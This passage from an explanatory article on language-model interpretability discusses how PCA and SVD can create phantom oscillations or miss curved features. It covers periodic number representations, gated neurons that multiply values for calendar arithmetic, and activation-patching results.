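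cos(πk(n − ½)/100)

The first three components account for 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance. The first follows half a cosine wave between 1 and 100, and the second follows a full one. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2t = 2 cos²t − 1.

These waves appear because the distance between two vectors depends only on how far apart their numbers are. The argument is simplest when the scale closes into a circle. Multiplying a pattern by the table of dot products then gives a weighted sum of shifted copies of that pattern. Shifted copies of a wave add up to a wave of the same frequency, so waves are eigenvectors of the table. On an open scale, the ends change this argument, but the result is still a series of waves. Slow waves have the most variance when nearby values have similar vectors.

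Random drift has almost the same effect. Suppose each token's vector differs from the previous token's by an independent random step. In a space with many dimensions, such steps are almost perpendicular to one another and about equally long. The vector after n steps is then the sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors, as in the example with 99 features. PCA would show smooth waves over the course of a text, even though the steps were random.

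Gurnee and colleagues give a related explanation for the ripples in Haiku's curve. They started with 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. When they kept only the first five eigenvectors of the table of similarities, the similarities rose and fell with distance. Packing many ordered values into a few dimensions therefore produces ripples, so the ripples don't show that Haiku counts by combining waves.

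Several controls help to separate real periodic features from these artefacts:

- **Check the frequencies.** Phantom oscillations typically give each component its own frequency, with more variance at lower frequencies. Smoothness alone would not produce the peaks that Kantamneni and Tegmark found at periods 2, 5 and 10. Their period of 100 is less certain. They were wary of low frequencies and chose it partly because our number system has base 10.
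- **Simulate a comparison.** A random walk with steps of the same average size shows which curves smoothness alone would produce.
- **Shuffle the values.** A helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the fit doesn't succeed merely because it is flexible. Shuffling also destroys the smoothness, however, so it can't rule out a phantom oscillation.
- **Intervene on a new task.** Feucht and colleagues fitted periodic directions on plain addition and used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. A phantom oscillation would be unlikely to transfer in this way. They had to make the periodic terms ten times as large as normal, however, so the edited activations were unusual.

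### Curved features and non-linear computation

A model can process a curved feature linearly. The weekday head, for example, moves points around a circle with an ordinary matrix, and a fixed decomposition of that matrix can miss the curve. A model can also process straight features non-linearly, for instance with a neuron that responds only when two yes-or-no features are both present. A fixed matrix decomposition can miss that computation.

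Calendar arithmetic shows how the two can combine. Moving every day forward by two is linear, but a model that also has to handle other shifts needs a rotation that depends on the prompt. If a is the angle of the starting day and b the angle of the shift, the answer requires

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Applying a fixed matrix to the sum of the two vectors gives one term that depends on a and one that depends on b, but never a product of the two. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use this identity to add numbers, although they could not isolate the calculation in GPT-J.

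In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's addition to 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86 per cent.

The MLP layers of this model are gated, so each of these neurons multiplies two numbers that it reads from the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28, on questions about months, days and hours, one factor reads the starting value and the other reads the shift. In one neuron, the first factor reads whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second reads whether the shift leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. An SVD of the weights behind either factor would give the directions that factor reads, but would not show that the neuron multiplies the two factors.

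Softmax has a similar effect in the boundary heads. The ripples in Haiku's curves raise the scores of some incorrect line widths, but those widths get little attention after softmax as long as the correct width scores clearly higher. The SVD of the QK matrix describes the scores before softmax.

### Looking for the shape inside the subspace

SVD can still be useful for curved features if researchers use it only to find the subspace each feature lies in. Franco and colleagues point out that singular vectors can align with features even if some of those features aren't one-dimensional. A feature may lie in a subspace spanned by a few singular vectors, and researchers can then use a second method to look for its shape there.

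In the weekday example, the two singular values for the plane of the circle are equal, but this still works if they are well separated from the head's other singular values. Engels and colleagues' five-dimensional subspace and Gurnee and colleagues' six-dimensional one show that a small subspace can contain enough of a curve to change a model's output. But both came from PCA of activations, so they don't show that the leading singular vectors of a QK matrix would span the right subspace.

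If the feature's values are known, the second method can be a regression on sines and cosines, which researchers should test on values they left out of the fit. If the values are unknown, they can use persistent homology, which connects points over increasing distances and records the loops that remain over a wide range of distances. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) applied it to nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth. Persistent homology and t-SNE, which maps similar points close together, both indicated a ring, whereas an earlier PCA plot had suggested clusters.

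If truncation completely removes a distinction, no later method can restore it from what remains. With only one of its two components, the weekday head gives identical outputs for Tuesday and Sunday. In the number example, the first two components still give every number its own point, but neighbouring numbers are so close that moderate noise makes them hard to tell apart. Adding more components from the same head would not recover Haiku's curves, because the model builds them from the outputs of several heads.

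Two values can merge even when the researcher keeps every component. For example, a head that reads only the circle with period 10 gets the same input from 3 and 13. In that case, the decomposition correctly shows that the head uses only the last digit.

Patching can show whether a truncated subspace has lost information that the model needs. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activation for one number in an addition problem with the activation for another number, either in full or approximated. At the best layer for each method, the full activation raised the logit of the new correct answer by 8.34, the first nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a helix with nine terms raised it by 7.21.

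Both approximations had nine dimensions, so choosing dimensions by shape preserved more of what addition needs than choosing them by variance. A nine-term polynomial scored only 3.09, so the shape also has to be the right one. But the principal components did better than the helix at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the helix leaves out information about numbers that those tasks use.
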